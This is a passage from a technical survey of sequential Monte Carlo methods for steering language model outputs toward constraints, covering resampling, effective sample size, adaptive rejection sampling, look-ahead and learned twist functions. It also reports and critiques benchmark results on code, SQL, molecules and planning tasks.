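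3. **Reweight.** The program multiplies each particle's weight by (base probability of the token / proposal probability of the token) × (prefix score after the token / prefix score before it).
4. **Resample if necessary.** If the weights have become too unequal, the program draws N particles from the current set, with replacement and in proportion to their weights. Each one then gets the old average weight.
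5. **Repeat.** The program returns to the second step until every particle has ended, then picks one in proportion to its weight.

The prefix score in the third step is any provisional judgment of an unfinished text, such as 1 if it is still legal and 0 if not. With token masking as the proposal and no other score, the whole factor is the allowed mass. Loula and colleagues add a second score for checks that are too slow to run on every possible token, such as executing a half-written program:

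new weight = old weight × allowed mass × (slow score after / slow score before)

The slow check then runs only on the token that each particle has drawn, and not on the entire vocabulary.

The usual measure of how unequal the weights are is the effective sample size:

ESS = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

The ESS equals N if all weights are the same and approaches 1 if a single particle holds nearly all the weight. In the example it is 2.6² / 1.7, or about 4, so the ten weighted particles are roughly as informative as four exact samples. A common rule is to resample when the ESS falls below N/2, which would trigger resampling here. Loula and colleagues give N/3 as an example threshold, which would not. *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses 0.9N.

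Resampling picks each "a" particle with a probability of about 4% per draw and each "b" particle with 35%. On average, this leaves three particles with "a" and seven with "b", each with a weight of 0.26. If the text continued, most of the computation would go to continuations of "b".

The draw also adds noise, so programs don't resample when the weights are nearly equal. Ten independent draws miss every particle with "a" about 2.5% of the time. Systematic resampling reduces this risk. It lays the particles end to end on a line, each as long as its weight, and picks the particle under each of ten evenly spaced marks. One random number shifts all the marks together. If the particles with "a" are next to each other on the line, three or four of the ten picks always have "a".

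The last step can go wrong if the program returns the particle with the highest weight. *GrammarRL* (2026) points out that all weights are equal just after resampling, so the choice would be arbitrary. At other times, choosing the highest weight would favour some valid outputs over others in a way that the target distribution does not.

### SMC steering

In 2023, Lew and colleagues introduced SMC as a way to steer large language models. They define a task by a starting text, a rule for extending it at random and a non-negative score for each extension. The target distribution gives each text its probability under the extension rule multiplied by all its scores, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. They call this a Feynman-Kac Transformer model, after the formulas in probability theory on which it is based.

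Different rules and scores can lead to the same target. For a hard constraint, the rule can draw from the base model, with a score of 1 for a legal text and 0 for an illegal one, or from the masked distribution, with the allowed mass as the score. In the second case, the mask already enforces the constraint, but a score of 1 would bring back the bias of masking. Lew and colleagues describe the allowed mass as a form of "hindsight", because it penalizes a text for how hard it was to continue legally.

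In the example that limits words to at most five letters, once a particle ends in "mortg", the base model puts nearly all its probability on completing the forbidden word "mortgage". If the allowed continuations have a combined probability of 0.01, the particle loses 99% of its weight in one step, and resampling will probably replace it with a particle that doesn't contain "mortg". In the published demonstration, SMC continued "The Fed says" with "it will buy $100B in debt per month" and two other natural sentences within the limit.

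Like SMC, beam search keeps several partial texts, but it searches for the most probable complete text, which is often very short. With a large beam, it continued the same prompt with the single word "no". The base model gives that answer a probability of only about 1 in 125,000, but each long answer is even less likely because the probability is spread over so many variants. A larger beam makes this problem worse, whereas more particles bring SMC closer to the target distribution.

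Lew and colleagues changed the standard algorithm in two ways. The first is resampling without replacement. Each unfinished particle produces K clones, which draw their next tokens independently, and the program then reduces the set to N particles without picking any clone twice. It keeps the clones with the highest weights, samples from the rest and adjusts the weights so that the estimate of Z stays unbiased. This preserves more variety than ordinary resampling, although two clones of the same particle that draw the same token still have the same text.

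The second change is a shared cache. Particles often share long prefixes, especially after resampling. The program stores all the texts in one tree, along with the model's attention keys and values for every token, so the model never processes the same prefix twice.

According to the paper, the method takes about as much computation as beam search. This is plausible, since ten particles and a beam of ten both need about ten model runs per token, roughly ten times as many as ordinary sampling. Running the particles in parallel shortens the wait. *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo* (McCurdy, Vigly and colleagues, 2026) later reported that, with 32 particles, three small models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters still produced more than 100 words per minute, but a model with eight billion parameters did not.

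The 2023 workshop paper has demonstrations but no benchmarks. Its one quantitative result is for prompt intersection, the task of writing a continuation that is likely after each of two different prompts. Lew and colleagues ran SMC ten times at each setting and averaged the logarithm of the estimated Z. This average lies below the true logarithm, and the smaller the gap, the closer the outputs must be to the target. The average was closer to the true logarithm with a proposal that used both prompts than with one that used only the first and accounted for the second through the weights.

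Chan and colleagues later used the same task to show the error that the weights correct. They combined the GPT-2 prompts "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is" in two ways and scored 200 continuations. Multiplying the two probabilities token by token, and rescaling each time, favoured openings such as "a", which are common after both prompts, so it overrated "a great guy" and underrated "Carl Sagan". These scores correlated at only 0.09 with GPT-2's own outputs for "My favorite physicist and author is", compared with 0.96 when the probabilities of whole continuations were multiplied. This was a toy experiment with an old model.

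### Hindsight and look-ahead

Plain SMC does not predict how a text will end. It commits to "a" and lowers the weight only one token later, when the base model assigns hardly any probability to legal tokens. Ten rollouts from the prefix "a", run before the sampler commits to it, would show that about nine fail.

The five-digit example, in which 00000 and all strings starting with 1 are valid, shows this correction digit by digit. Under masking, five of ten particles would typically start with 0. These can then only add zeros, so each further digit halves their weight, while the particles that start with 1 keep a weight of 1.

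| Digits written | Weight of a particle starting with 0 | Share of total weight on strings starting with 0 | ESS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 10 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 33% | 9.0 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 20% | 7.4 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 11% | 6.2 |
| 5 | 0.0625 | 5.9% | 5.6 |

The final share of 5.9% is the correct value, 1/17. A sampler with access to the success probabilities would start with 0 only that often. SMC reaches the same proportions, but half of its computation goes to strings that end up with almost no weight.

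The correction depends on evidence that appears before the text is finished. If a program can check only the finished text, and the base model is the proposal, all weights stay equal until the end, so the ESS never falls and resampling never happens. The final check then sets each weight to 1 or 0, and SMC reduces to ordinary sampling followed by reweighting. McCurdy and colleagues built their rejection-sampling baseline this way, by making the prefix check accept everything.

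A rough score for partial texts can provide earlier evidence of whether they will satisfy the constraint. McCurdy and colleagues wanted sentences in which "enjoy" comes before a verb ending in "-ing", as in "I enjoy cooking". Parsing the grammar at every token would be slow, so a simple pattern search rewards partial texts that contain "enjoy", and a parser checks only the finished text. The rough score does not change the target distribution, because the last reweighting step divides it out. Suppose a partial text scores 1 if the search finds "enjoy" and 0.1 otherwise. A text's weight is multiplied by 10 when the search finds the word. A valid text that the search missed gets the same factor at the end, and an invalid text ends with a weight of 0 in either case. The only requirement is that a partial text may score 0 only if none of its completions can satisfy the constraint.

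A hint of this kind already contains some look-ahead. The ideal prefix score is the success probability, and a trained guide that predicts it can replace the pattern search. Lin and Eisner (2018), in *Neural Particle Smoothing for Sampling from Conditional Sequence Models*, separate a text's "score-so-far" from its "score-to-go". Conventional particle methods use only the score-so-far. Lin and Eisner's task was to label each word of a given sentence, so they could train a network to read the sentence from right to left and estimate the score-to-go. In text generation there are no later words to read, so the estimate has to come from the prefix alone.

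### How many particles it takes

As the number of particles N grows, SMC's outputs approach the target distribution. Under standard conditions, *Elements of Sequential Monte Carlo* bounds the remaining mismatch by a constant divided by N. That constant can be enormous, so the bound is little help in judging whether ten particles are enough.

*The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) shows that in many settings, about e^KL samples are both necessary and sufficient for importance sampling. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures the mismatch between proposal and target as the average of ln(target probability / proposal probability) over texts drawn from the target. If the proposal is the base model and the constraint is yes-or-no, e^KL is exactly 1/Z, the average number of tries in rejection sampling. In the two-token example, e^KL is 3.8,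 and masking reduces it to 1.8.

The divergence adds up over a text, and each addition multiplies the number of samples needed. For a text of ten independent pairs like the one in the example, importance sampling with masking would need about 290 samples, and for twenty pairs about 82,000. Past the threshold, the guaranteed improvement is slow. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) derives an error term that shrinks with the fourth root of the sample size, so halving it takes 16 times as many samples.

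Resampling can prevent this growth. In the text made of pairs, SMC would correct the share of "a" after each pair, before the next mismatch could compound the first. *Elements of Sequential Monte Carlo* shows the benefit on a simple numerical time series with ten particles. With resampling, the average log-probability per step was −2.47 after ten steps and −2.77 after 40, compared with −2.76 and −9.86 without it.

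But resampling helps only if the weights reveal the problem in time. Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, prove a bound for SMC that draws from the base model and resamples at every token. Its total variation distance from the target is at most

√( T² × C × (D + 1) / N )

T is the number of tokens, and C is the largest factor by which one token can raise the success probability. In the two-token example, C is 10 because adding "!" to "a" raises the probability from 0.1 to 1. D measures how far the prefix scores are from the true success probabilities at the position where they differ most, and it is 0 for perfect scores. If the constraint gives no evidence before the end, D can be as large as 1/Z − 1, so the number of particles needed can grow as fast as the number of tries in rejection sampling.

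The bound is too pessimistic for choosing N. For 100 tokens, perfect scores and a C of 10, it requires ten million particles to bring the distance down to 0.1. However, Golowich and colleagues prove that even with perfect scores, the number of particles standard SMC needs grows at least with the square root of the length. SMC would be the wrong way to use perfect scores if they were available, because the next-token rule would then produce an exact sample from a single text.

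Imperfect scores increase the computation every method needs. *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (2026) considers scores that violate the Bellman equation by a factor of at most 1 + ε per step. In the worst case, the computation any sampler needs over T steps grows in proportion to (1 + ε)^(2T/3). For 100 steps, this factor is about 4 with an error of 2% and about 190,000 with an error of 20%.

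### Collapse, lost variety and dead ends

Without resampling, one particle eventually holds nearly all the weight, so the ESS falls close to 1 and the other particles contribute almost nothing to the result. Resampling evens out the weights, but copies of the same particle share their whole past. *Elements of Sequential Monte Carlo* calls this path degeneracy and illustrates it with five particles, each six steps long, that all descend from a single first step.

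This can happen even if no particle is better than another. With ten particles of equal weight and independent resampling at every token, chance alone usually leaves them all with one common ancestor within about 20 tokens. The outputs of a single run then begin with the same words and differ only near the end. This may not matter if only one output is needed, but anyone who needs a varied batch is better off taking one output from each of several independent runs.

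Within a run, the simplest remedies are to resample only when the ESS is low and to use systematic resampling. *Elements of Sequential Monte Carlo* warns that systematic resampling can fail to converge for some orderings of the particles. Using more particles delays the loss of variety but doesn't prevent it. *Sampling for Quality* (2026) restores variety after resampling with Metropolis-Hastings moves, which propose a change to a particle and accept or reject it by a rule that preserves the target distribution. These moves take more computation.

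Prefix scores can make the collapse happen earlier. Giannone, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling*, studied this in mathematical reasoning, where a reward model scores partial solutions. The reward model scored early steps much higher than their eventual success justified, which made the weights very unequal, and the sampler discarded solutions that might still have turned out right. Runs with a higher ESS solved more problems.

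Their remedy flattens the resampling probabilities during the first half of a solution whenever the ESS drops to half the number of particles or less. A variant also generates one more step for each particle and factors in that step's score before resampling. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, flattening raised accuracy on the MATH500 problem set from 60% to 66% but made no difference on the easier GSM8K set. The tests used 128 problems from each set, so the gain on MATH500 was eight problems. The published formula does not correct the weights for the flattening. This moves the outputs away from the target distribution, but it matters little when the aim is a right answer.

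Comparing particles at different stages can also lead to bad resampling decisions. One particle may be in the middle of a difficult line of code while another has just finished an easy one. Loula and colleagues therefore extend each particle by a complete line of Python before comparing weights.

Another kind of failure is a dead end, where all the particles have started words or clauses that have no good legal continuation. Resampling can't fix this because it only copies existing particles. If the base model is the proposal, the failure is obvious because every weight becomes 0. With masking, the particles keep nonzero weights, but the text becomes unnatural. The ESS may stay high because all the weights fall together, but their average drops sharply at one position. Logging the allowed mass at each token shows where this happened. Using more particles makes it more likely that one of them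 avoids the dead end, and a prefix score with some look-ahead can steer them away from it. A sampler that can delete tokens, such as VGB, can also back out.

The ESS can't detect a good kind of text that no particle has found. In the two-token example, all ten particles begin with "a" in one run in nine. Every weight is then 0.1 and the ESS is 10, its maximum, even though no particle has the better opening, "b". Chatterjee and Diaconis give a similar warning about judging importance sampling by the variance of its own samples. Repeating the run is a better check. The estimate of Z is 0.10 when no particle begins with "b", 0.26 when two do and 0.42 when four do. Estimates that differ this much between runs mean that ten particles are too few. Agreement between runs is weaker evidence that there are enough particles, because every run can miss a sufficiently rare kind of text.

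## Sequential Monte Carlo on code, queries and other checkable outputs

In 2025, Loula and colleagues tested SMC steering on four tasks whose outputs a program can check. They compared seven methods with different combinations of components, so the results indicate which components produce the gains.

### Cheap checks and slow checks

Loula and colleagues put cheap checks, such as a grammar, into the proposal as a token mask, and slow checks into the particle weights.

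The SQL task needs both the grammar mask and the slow check. Suppose a database has a table "singer" with a column "singer_id", and a table "concert" without that column. The grammar contains the names of all tables and columns, so it blocks a query for the nonexistent "song_id". It allows "SELECT singer_id FROM concert" because both names exist. Only the slow check can detect that "concert" has no such column, and only after the query has named its tables. By then the wrong column is several tokens back, too late for a mask to block it. The slow check sets the particle's weight to 0, and resampling replaces the particle with a copy of another.

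A score of 0 for a partial Python program safely rules out every continuation, because later lines can't undo a crash. The same holds for planning goals written as a list of conditions that must all be true, because adding conditions can't make a violated one true.

### Four tasks and seven methods

- Planning goals: the model translates an English description of stacked blocks into a formal goal. The slow check simulates a plan known to achieve the true goal and tests whether the conditions written so far hold at the end. The score is the share of goals that match the true one.
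- Molecules: after 20 examples, the model writes another molecule in SMILES, a notation that represents molecules as strings. The slow check looks for chemically impossible bonds. The score is a standard index of drug-likeness from 0 to 1.
- Python: the model solves data-science problems. There is no grammar mask, because the base model's Python was already grammatical. The slow check runs the finished statements on a test case and looks for runtime errors, but ignores the answer. The score is the share of programs that pass the tests.
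- SQL: the model turns a question about a database into a query. The score is the share of queries that return the same result as the reference query.

The base model was Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, except on Python, where it was a 70-billion-parameter Llama. The particle methods used ten particles, and their score is the expected score of one particle drawn in proportion to its weight. In the table, "correction" means multiplying a particle's weight by the allowed mass.

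| Method | Goals | Molecules | Python | SQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.063 | 0.132 | 0.213 | 0.531 |
| Masking | 0.086 | 0.189 | – | 0.559 |
| Masking, correction | 0.083 | 0.228 | – | 0.597 |
| Masking, correction, resampling | 0.401 | 0.205 | – | 0.596 |
| Masking, slow check | 0.289 | 0.392 | – | 0.581 |
| Masking, slow check, correction | 0.257 | 0.404 | 0.346 | 0.618 |
| Full SMC (all components) | 0.419 | 0.577 | 0.407 | 0.620 |

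### Which components helped

The slow check produced large gains on three tasks. Adding it to masking more than tripled the score on goals and doubled it on molecules. For Python, where the base model is the proposal, using the slow check without resampling amounts to writing ten programs and returning one that doesn't crash, which raised the score from 0.213 to 0.346.

On SQL, the slow check added only 0.022 to masking, while the correction added 0.038. The correction helped less elsewhere. On molecules, it brought a small gain without the slow check and no clear gain with it, and on goals it made no significant difference. Loula and colleagues conclude that the bias from masking may be milder in these tasks than in ordinary prose.

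Resampling made no difference on SQL. On molecules, it raised the score from 0.404 to 0.577 with the slow check but lowered it from 0.228 to 0.205 without it. Resampling can only act on differences between weights, and the probability mass that the SMILES grammar allows apparently predicts little about whether the bonds will be valid. For Python, the gain from 0.346 to 0.407 is less certain because the 95% confidence intervals overlap.

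On goals, without the slow check, resampling raised the score from 0.083 to 0.401, almost as high as full SMC. This gap is hard to explain because the methods with and without resampling have the same target distribution, so their scores should converge as the number of particles grows. With 50 particles, however, the score was 0.069 without resampling and 0.595 with it. Either 50 particles are far too few for importance sampling on this task, or the two runs differed in some other way. With a one-billion-parameter model, resampling raised the score only from 0.037 to 0.052.

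### Particles, model size and time

Loula and colleagues also varied the number of particles, this time using the 8-billion-parameter model for Python as well. The table compares full SMC with importance sampling, which is the same method without resampling.

| Task | Importance sampling: 5, 10, 50 particles | Full SMC: 5, 10, 50 particles |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | 0.216, 0.257, 0.393 | 0.319, 0.419, 0.611 |
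| Molecules | 0.411, 0.404, 0.389 | 0.552, 0.577, 0.569 |
| Python | 0.204, 0.223, 0.218 | 0.224, 0.285, 0.292 |
| SQL | 0.611, 0.618, 0.626 | 0.620, 0.620, 0.622 |

On every task except goals, five particles with resampling did about as well as 50 without it, or better. On goals, ten particles with resampling beat 50 without it. Using more than ten particles clearly helped only on goals, and the number of particles hardly mattered on SQL.

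A small model with full SMC can outscore a much larger one without it. On molecules, the 1-billion-parameter model with SMC scored 0.517, while the 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.132 unsteered and 0.392 with masking and the slow check. On goals, the small model with SMC scored 0.125, above the larger model's unsteered 0.063 but below its 0.289 with masking and the slow check. On SQL, the small model with SMC scored 0.348, below the larger model's unsteered 0.531.

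The slow checks took an average of 31 milliseconds per token for SQL, 11 for goals, 7 for Python and 0.3 for molecules. Most tokens need no new check, because the result changes only at the end of a clause or statement. The checks run on ordinary processors, which are cheaper than GPUs. Loula and colleagues call this overhead minimal, but it comes on top of running ten particles instead of one. The SQL figure is also much higher than the roughly 2 milliseconds per token that Dang and colleagues measured for masked generation with a model of the same size, although the set-ups are not directly comparable.

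Whether a method resamples seems to matter more than how it resamples. On SQL, the without-replacement resampling from the 2023 work on SMC steering scored 0.607 and ordinary resampling scored 0.620, with overlapping confidence intervals.

### Distance from the target distribution

Loula and colleagues also tested how closely each method's outputs follow the target distribution, which a higher score doesn't prove. They ran each method 100 times on the same problem and averaged the logarithm of its estimate of Z, the mean particle weight. As in the 2023 test on prompt intersection, a higher average suggests outputs closer to the target, here measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence. They repeated any run in which all particles failed, because a method that sometimes returns an invalid output has an infinite divergence.

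Without the correction, the outputs were significantly further from the target on all four tasks. Resampling brought them significantly closer on goals and Python, but not on molecules or SQL. The paper presents these results as matching the scores, yet molecules had one of the largest gains in score from resampling. Molecules are scored on drug-likeness, which is not part of the constraint, so a sampler can raise that score without getting closer to the target. The estimates also cover only one problem per task, the one with median accuracy.

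The weights were useful as a measure of confidence. Loula and colleagues grouped equivalent outputs, added up their weights and correlated the totals with the scores. With full SMC, the correlation was 0.83 for molecules, 0.81 for SQL, 0.79 for goals and 0.37 for Python. A user could therefore treat an SQL query with a low total weight as doubtful, but the same rule would be much less reliable for Python.

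### Adaptive weighted rejection sampling

Testing every token in the vocabulary can be slow even for a grammar, so Loula and colleagues tested a random subset and divided each legal token's probability by its chance of being in the subset. Suppose the only two legal tokens have probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, and the subset contains one or the other with equal chance. The estimate of their total probability is then 0.6 or 0.2, which averages to the correct 0.4.

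Lipkin and colleagues developed adaptive weighted rejection sampling (AWRS), which needs far fewer tests and works with any yes-or-no check. It chooses a token as follows.

1. The program draws a token from the base model's distribution and checks it.
2. If the token fails, the program removes it, rescales the remaining probabilities and draws again. The first token that passes becomes the particle's next token.
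3. The program keeps drawing in the same way until a second token passes, which may be the same one again. This second round serves only to estimate the allowed mass.
4. The estimate is (1 − R) / (n + 1), where R is the total probability of the tokens rejected in the first round and n is the number rejected in both rounds.

The chosen token follows exactly the distribution that masking would give. In the two-token example, the base model gives "!" probability 0.1 after "a". If "?" has the remaining 0.9, three sequences of draws are possible.

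| Draws | Chance | Estimate of allowed mass |
|---|---|---|
| "?" fails, "!" passes, "!" passes | 90% | 0.05 |
| "!" passes, "?" fails, "!" passes | 9% | 0.5 |
| "!" passes, "!" passes | 1% | 1 |

The estimates vary widely, but their average is exactly 0.1, the true allowed mass. SMC remains valid with such estimates because they are unbiased. A more obvious estimate keeps failed tokens in the pool and divides 1 by the number of draws until the first success, but it would average 0.26 in this example.

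AWRS is fast because it never draws most illegal tokens, so it doesn't have to check them. In the first round, the chance of drawing an illegal token with probability p before any legal one is p / (p + A), where A is the total probability of the legal tokens. If A is 0.1, this chance is 83% for an illegal token with probability 0.5, but only 0.1% for one with probability 0.0001. In a test on pattern matching, AWRS typically checked two or three tokens per step. It gets faster as the base model improves, because a better model puts more probability on legal tokens.

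Lipkin and colleagues compared methods on three of the earlier tasks and two new ones: writing JSON documents to a given specification and strings that match a complex pattern. The table gives accuracy, with seconds per problem in parentheses.

| Method | SQL | JSON | Goals | Molecules | Patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, 1 text | 0.530 (0.8) | 0.683 (2.4) | 0.032 (1.1) | 0.150 (0.5) | 0.570 (0.10) |
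| Adaptive rejection, 1 text | 0.569 (1.1) | 0.781 (3.8) | 0.180 (0.8) | 0.568 (0.6) | 0.993 (0.13) |
| 10 texts, checked when finished | 0.600 (2.8) | 0.845 (6.2) | 0.205 (4.6) | 0.539 (2.0) | 0.781 (0.28) |
| SMC, check only in the weights, 10 particles | 0.596 (2.9) | 0.866 (6.3) | 0.479 (3.2) | 0.549 (2.0) | 0.796 (0.20) |
| SMC with AWRS, 5 particles | 0.608 (5.3) | 0.903 (10.5) | 0.528 (2.6) | 0.568 (1.5) | 0.990 (0.36) |

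The method in the second row chooses tokens using only the first round, so it samples from the same distribution as masking. Full masking was practical only for patterns, where it took 6.91 seconds per problem, about 50 times as long as adaptive rejection.

Adding SMC to adaptive rejection greatly improved scores on the goals task and helped on JSON and SQL, but it made no difference on the molecules or patterns tasks. Lipkin and colleagues point out that the checks for the last two allow a prefix only if it has a valid completion, so generation can't reach a dead end. Masking can still distort the proportions of valid outputs in such cases, but the distortion would be hard to detect from these scores.

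On SQL, generating ten complete queries and then checking them was about as accurate as SMC with AWRS and took half the time. The paper claims that AWRS is faster than earlier SMC on every task, but it bases this on comparing runs with different numbers of particles, in which AWRS can match the older method with fewer.

Much of the gain from resampling in Loula and colleagues' molecule experiment probably came from making up for a check that was too slow to use in the proposal. With only the grammar in the mask, they scored 0.189, and they needed full SMC with ten particles to reach 0.577. Adaptive rejection reached 0.568 with a single text, using the same base model and the same check for impossible bonds.

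*Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (2025) applies the idea of removing failures to whole outputs. Its accepted samples follow the target distribution exactly, so they don't need weights. In the two-token example, again with "?" as the only alternative to "!", the base model outputs "a?" 72% of the time. Once the sampler has drawn and removed that output, the chance that the next draw succeeds rises from 26% to 93%. The method also rules out any invalid prefixes it finds, so each failure can eliminate many outputs.

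### Reward-guided SMC with look-ahead

*Sampling for Quality* adds rollouts to SMC to estimate how an unfinished text will continue. For code, it works as follows.

1. Sixteen particles each write a block of 64 tokens at low temperature, meaning that the sampler raises the base model's probabilities to the fourth power and rescales them, which favours likely tokens.
2. The program computes a reward for each unfinished text from unit tests, with a smaller reward for valid syntax, and multiplies the particle's weight by the resulting prefix score.
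3. If the effective sample size falls too low, the program resamples.
4. For each duplicate with a low reward, the program proposes a different last block. It runs two rollouts from the old version and two from the new one to estimate their future rewards. The better the new version looks by comparison, the more likely the program is to accept it.

The paper calls the method training-free because the base model's weights stay fixed. For mathematics and science questions, however, the prefix scores come from reward models that others had trained to judge partial solutions.

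Only the fourth step uses look-ahead. The paper proves that, on average, a weight that includes the exact look-ahead term predicts a particle's final weight better than any other score based on the same prefix. However, using look-ahead for every particle would take many more rollouts. The weights are also based on sharpening probabilities token by token, while the fourth step is based on sharpening the probability of the whole text. The outputs therefore may not follow either distribution, which matters little when the aim is a correct answer.

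The table gives the share of correct answers from Qwen2.5-7B on programming (HumanEval), mathematics (MATH500) and graduate-level science (GPQA).

| Method | HumanEval | MATH500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.329 | 0.498 | 0.278 |
| Low temperature | 0.524 | 0.628 | 0.303 |
| Best-of-n | 0.609 | 0.650 | 0.282 |
| SMC, prefix scores only | 0.787 | 0.710 | 0.323 |
| SMC with look-ahead | 0.878 | 0.790 | 0.384 |
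| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 0.561 | 0.740 | 0.354 |

The HumanEval figures need careful interpretation because the sampler runs unit tests while generating code, and the final scoring runs unit tests too. The paper doesn't describe separate sets of tests. If the tests are the same, the score measures how well the search finds a program that passes known tests. In another HumanEval experiment, best-of-n ranked its samples by probability, without running the tests. A more informative baseline would draw the same number of programs and return one that passes.

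SMC with prefix scores alone uses the same rewards, so it is the fairest comparison in the table. The paper attributes the improvement of 9 percentage points on HumanEval to look-ahead. But the simpler version also lacks the step that rewrites duplicates, so the experiment can't separate the effect of better estimates from that of a second attempt. On GPQA with DeepSeek-Math-7B, however, the full method scored 0.424, below the 0.430 for plain low-temperature sampling.

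With more computation, the full method kept improving and reached a score of 0.94 on 82 HumanEval problems, while best-of-n and the simpler SMC levelled off at 0.73. To reach 0.94, the full method used about 144,000 tokens per problem, equivalent to 47 answers of the maximum permitted length.

### Who writes the checks

All these results depend on the quality of the checks, most of which people wrote by hand for a single task. The slow check in the goals task is especially informative because it uses a plan computed from the true goal. This is reasonable when inferring a goal from someone's observed actions, but impossible when only the English description is available. The Python check is more realistic, since a user who can supply a test case can also run the code on it to see whether it crashes.

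In *Self-Steering Language Models* (Grand, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o reads the task and writes a program that defines how to extend and score partial texts, and a one-billion-parameter Llama model then generates the text under SMC. On sentences with rules such as an exact number of characters or a given word in a given position, 81% of the outputs were valid with 32 particles, compared with 4% for the Llama model alone, 24% for GPT-4o alone and 95% for o1, a reasoning model from 2024. Coherence, as rated by another language model, fell from 9.0 to 5.7 out of 10. Without resampling, validity was slightly higher, at 87%, but coherence was lower, at 5.3.

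An automatically written program can also resample at the wrong moments. One task required certain words that were improbable under the prompt used for scoring. The program resampled after every word, so it tended to discard particles that had just included a required word, and the success rate fell beyond eight particles. Extending each particle until it contained a required word would have avoided this, but GPT-4o tended to write programs that advanced one word at a time.

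Loula and colleagues and Lipkin and colleagues both object to the expense of training a guide for each task, but neither group includes a trained guide among its baselines, so their experiments can't show whether the training would be worthwhile. In the SQL example, the hand-written check can't reject "singer_id" until the table name appears. A guide trained on finished queries might learn to lower the particle's weight as soon as that column appears, if the question is about concerts.

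## Learned guides inside sequential Monte Carlo

A trained guide can lower a particle's weight before a hand-written check finds an error, and SMC, unlike token-by-token steering, can correct many of the guide's mistakes. Zhao and colleagues combined the two for language models in 2024 in a method called twisted SMC. It replaces the hand-written prefix score with a learned one, called a twist and written ψ. The ideal twist is the success probability or any constant multiple of it.

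### How a twist steers particles

Twisted SMC follows the usual SMC rule and multiplies a particle's weight at each token by two ratios. The first is the token's base probability over its proposal probability, and the second is the twist after the token over the twist before it. At the last token, the true constraint score c(x) replaces the twist of the finished text. The twists then cancel from the final weight, as any other prefix score would, so they affect which texts the sampler explores but not the distribution it approaches as the number of particles grows.

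If the base model serves as the proposal, the twist only determines which particles are copied during resampling. It is usually more efficient to use the twist to choose tokens too, drawing each one in proportion to its base probability times the twist of the extended prefix. Zhao and colleagues call this the twist-induced proposal and prove that it minimizes the variance of the next weight. FUDGE picks tokens by the same rule, but without the weights that twisted SMC adds.

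The twist-induced proposal needs a score for every token in the vocabulary, so the twist network returns them all in one pass, as GeDi's guide does. The true classifier would need a separate pass for each possible final token, so the twist proposes the last token as well, and the classifier scores only the finished text.

The faulty guide from the two-token example scores "a" at 0.2 and "b" at 0.8 instead of 0.1 and 0.9. If the proposal always draws "!" as the second token, the calculation goes as follows.

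| | Text "a!" | Text "b!" |
|---|---|---|
| Base probability of the first token | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Guide's score | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Share under the proposal | 50% | 50% |
| Weight after the first token | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Factor for "!" | 0.1/0.2 = 0.5 | 0.9/0.8 = 1.125 |
| Final weight | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Share of total weight | 31% | 69% |

The guide proposes "a" half the time, and the final weights correct this to 31%. The mean of these weights, 0.26, is again the probability that the base model satisfies the constraint.

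The two weights are still equal after the first token, so resampling at that point would not help. With a twist-induced proposal, the weight factor at each position before the last is the average twist of the possible extensions, weighted by their base probabilities, divided by the twist of the current prefix. If the guide satisfies the Bellman equation, this factor is 1. Resampling before the end can therefore correct only the guide's inconsistencies. An error that is consistent from one position to the next does not affect the weights until the finished text is scored with the true constraint.

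A bad guide makes the sampler less efficient. Suppose its scores are reversed, with 0.9 for "a" and 0.1 for "b". The proposal then draws "b" only 2.7% of the time, and a "b!" particle gets a weight of 6.7, compared with 0.08 for "a!". With enough particles, the share of "a" still approaches 31%. But with ten particles, 76% of runs contain no "b", compared with 11% under plain token masking. Zhao and colleagues have the network output the logarithm of the twist, so the twist is always positive and never rules out a prefix that could succeed.

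### Contrastive twist learning

Zhao and colleagues also propose a way to train the twist. For each prefix length, it compares two distributions over prefixes. One is the target's, which says how often texts that satisfy the constraint begin with each prefix. The other is the distribution that the twist implies, the base model's probability of the prefix times ψ, rescaled to sum to 1. The loss is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the first to the second, added up over all lengths. If ψ had a separate adjustable value for every prefix, each training step would change it by

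change in ln ψ(prefix) ∝ target's share of the prefix − twist's share of the prefix

Training raises the scores of prefixes of samples from the target, called positive samples, and lowers the scores of prefixes of samples from the twist's own distribution, called negative samples. With the faulty guide, 31% of the positive samples and 50% of the negative samples begin with "a". Training therefore lowers the score of "a" and raises that of "b" until the shares match, which happens when the scores have a ratio of 1 to 9.

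When successes are common, rejection sampling can supply the positive samples. Otherwise the program draws a batch of complete texts from its current proposal and weights them by the true constraint. The same texts can serve as negative samples if their weights are based on the twist instead. In the table above, if the batch is evenly split, the final weights of 0.16 and 0.36 give the texts weighted 0.16 their correct 31% share of the positive samples. The equal weights of 0.32 give those texts a 50% share of the negative samples.

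This procedure can have trouble getting started. At first the twist is close to 1 everywhere, so the proposal is nearly the base model. If the constraint is yes-or-no and no text in the batch satisfies it, all the positive weights are 0, and training provides no information about the constraint until a sampled text happens to satisfy it. To avoid this in their comparisons of methods, Zhao and colleagues used classifier scores, which give even a poor text a small positive weight.

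The direction of the KL divergence also matters, because it makes the loss large when the twist gives a low score to prefixes that often lead to success. This suits SMC, since resampling may discard such prefixes and can't bring them back.

### Other training signals for a twist

Zhao and colleagues compare their loss with three alternatives. All four lead to the correct ratios between prefixes given a flexible enough network and long enough training, but each trains the network on different comparisons.

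| Method | What training compares |
|---|---|
| Contrastive | The target's prefixes with those favoured by the current twist |
| FUDGE | A predicted probability with the outcome of the finished text |
| Soft Q-learning | The twist of a prefix with the average twist one token later |
| SIXO | The target's prefixes with the base model's |

FUDGE has to learn the actual probability of success, which is hard when nearly all its training texts fail. A contrastive step gives positive and negative samples equal total weight, however rare successes are, as long as the program finds some positive samples.

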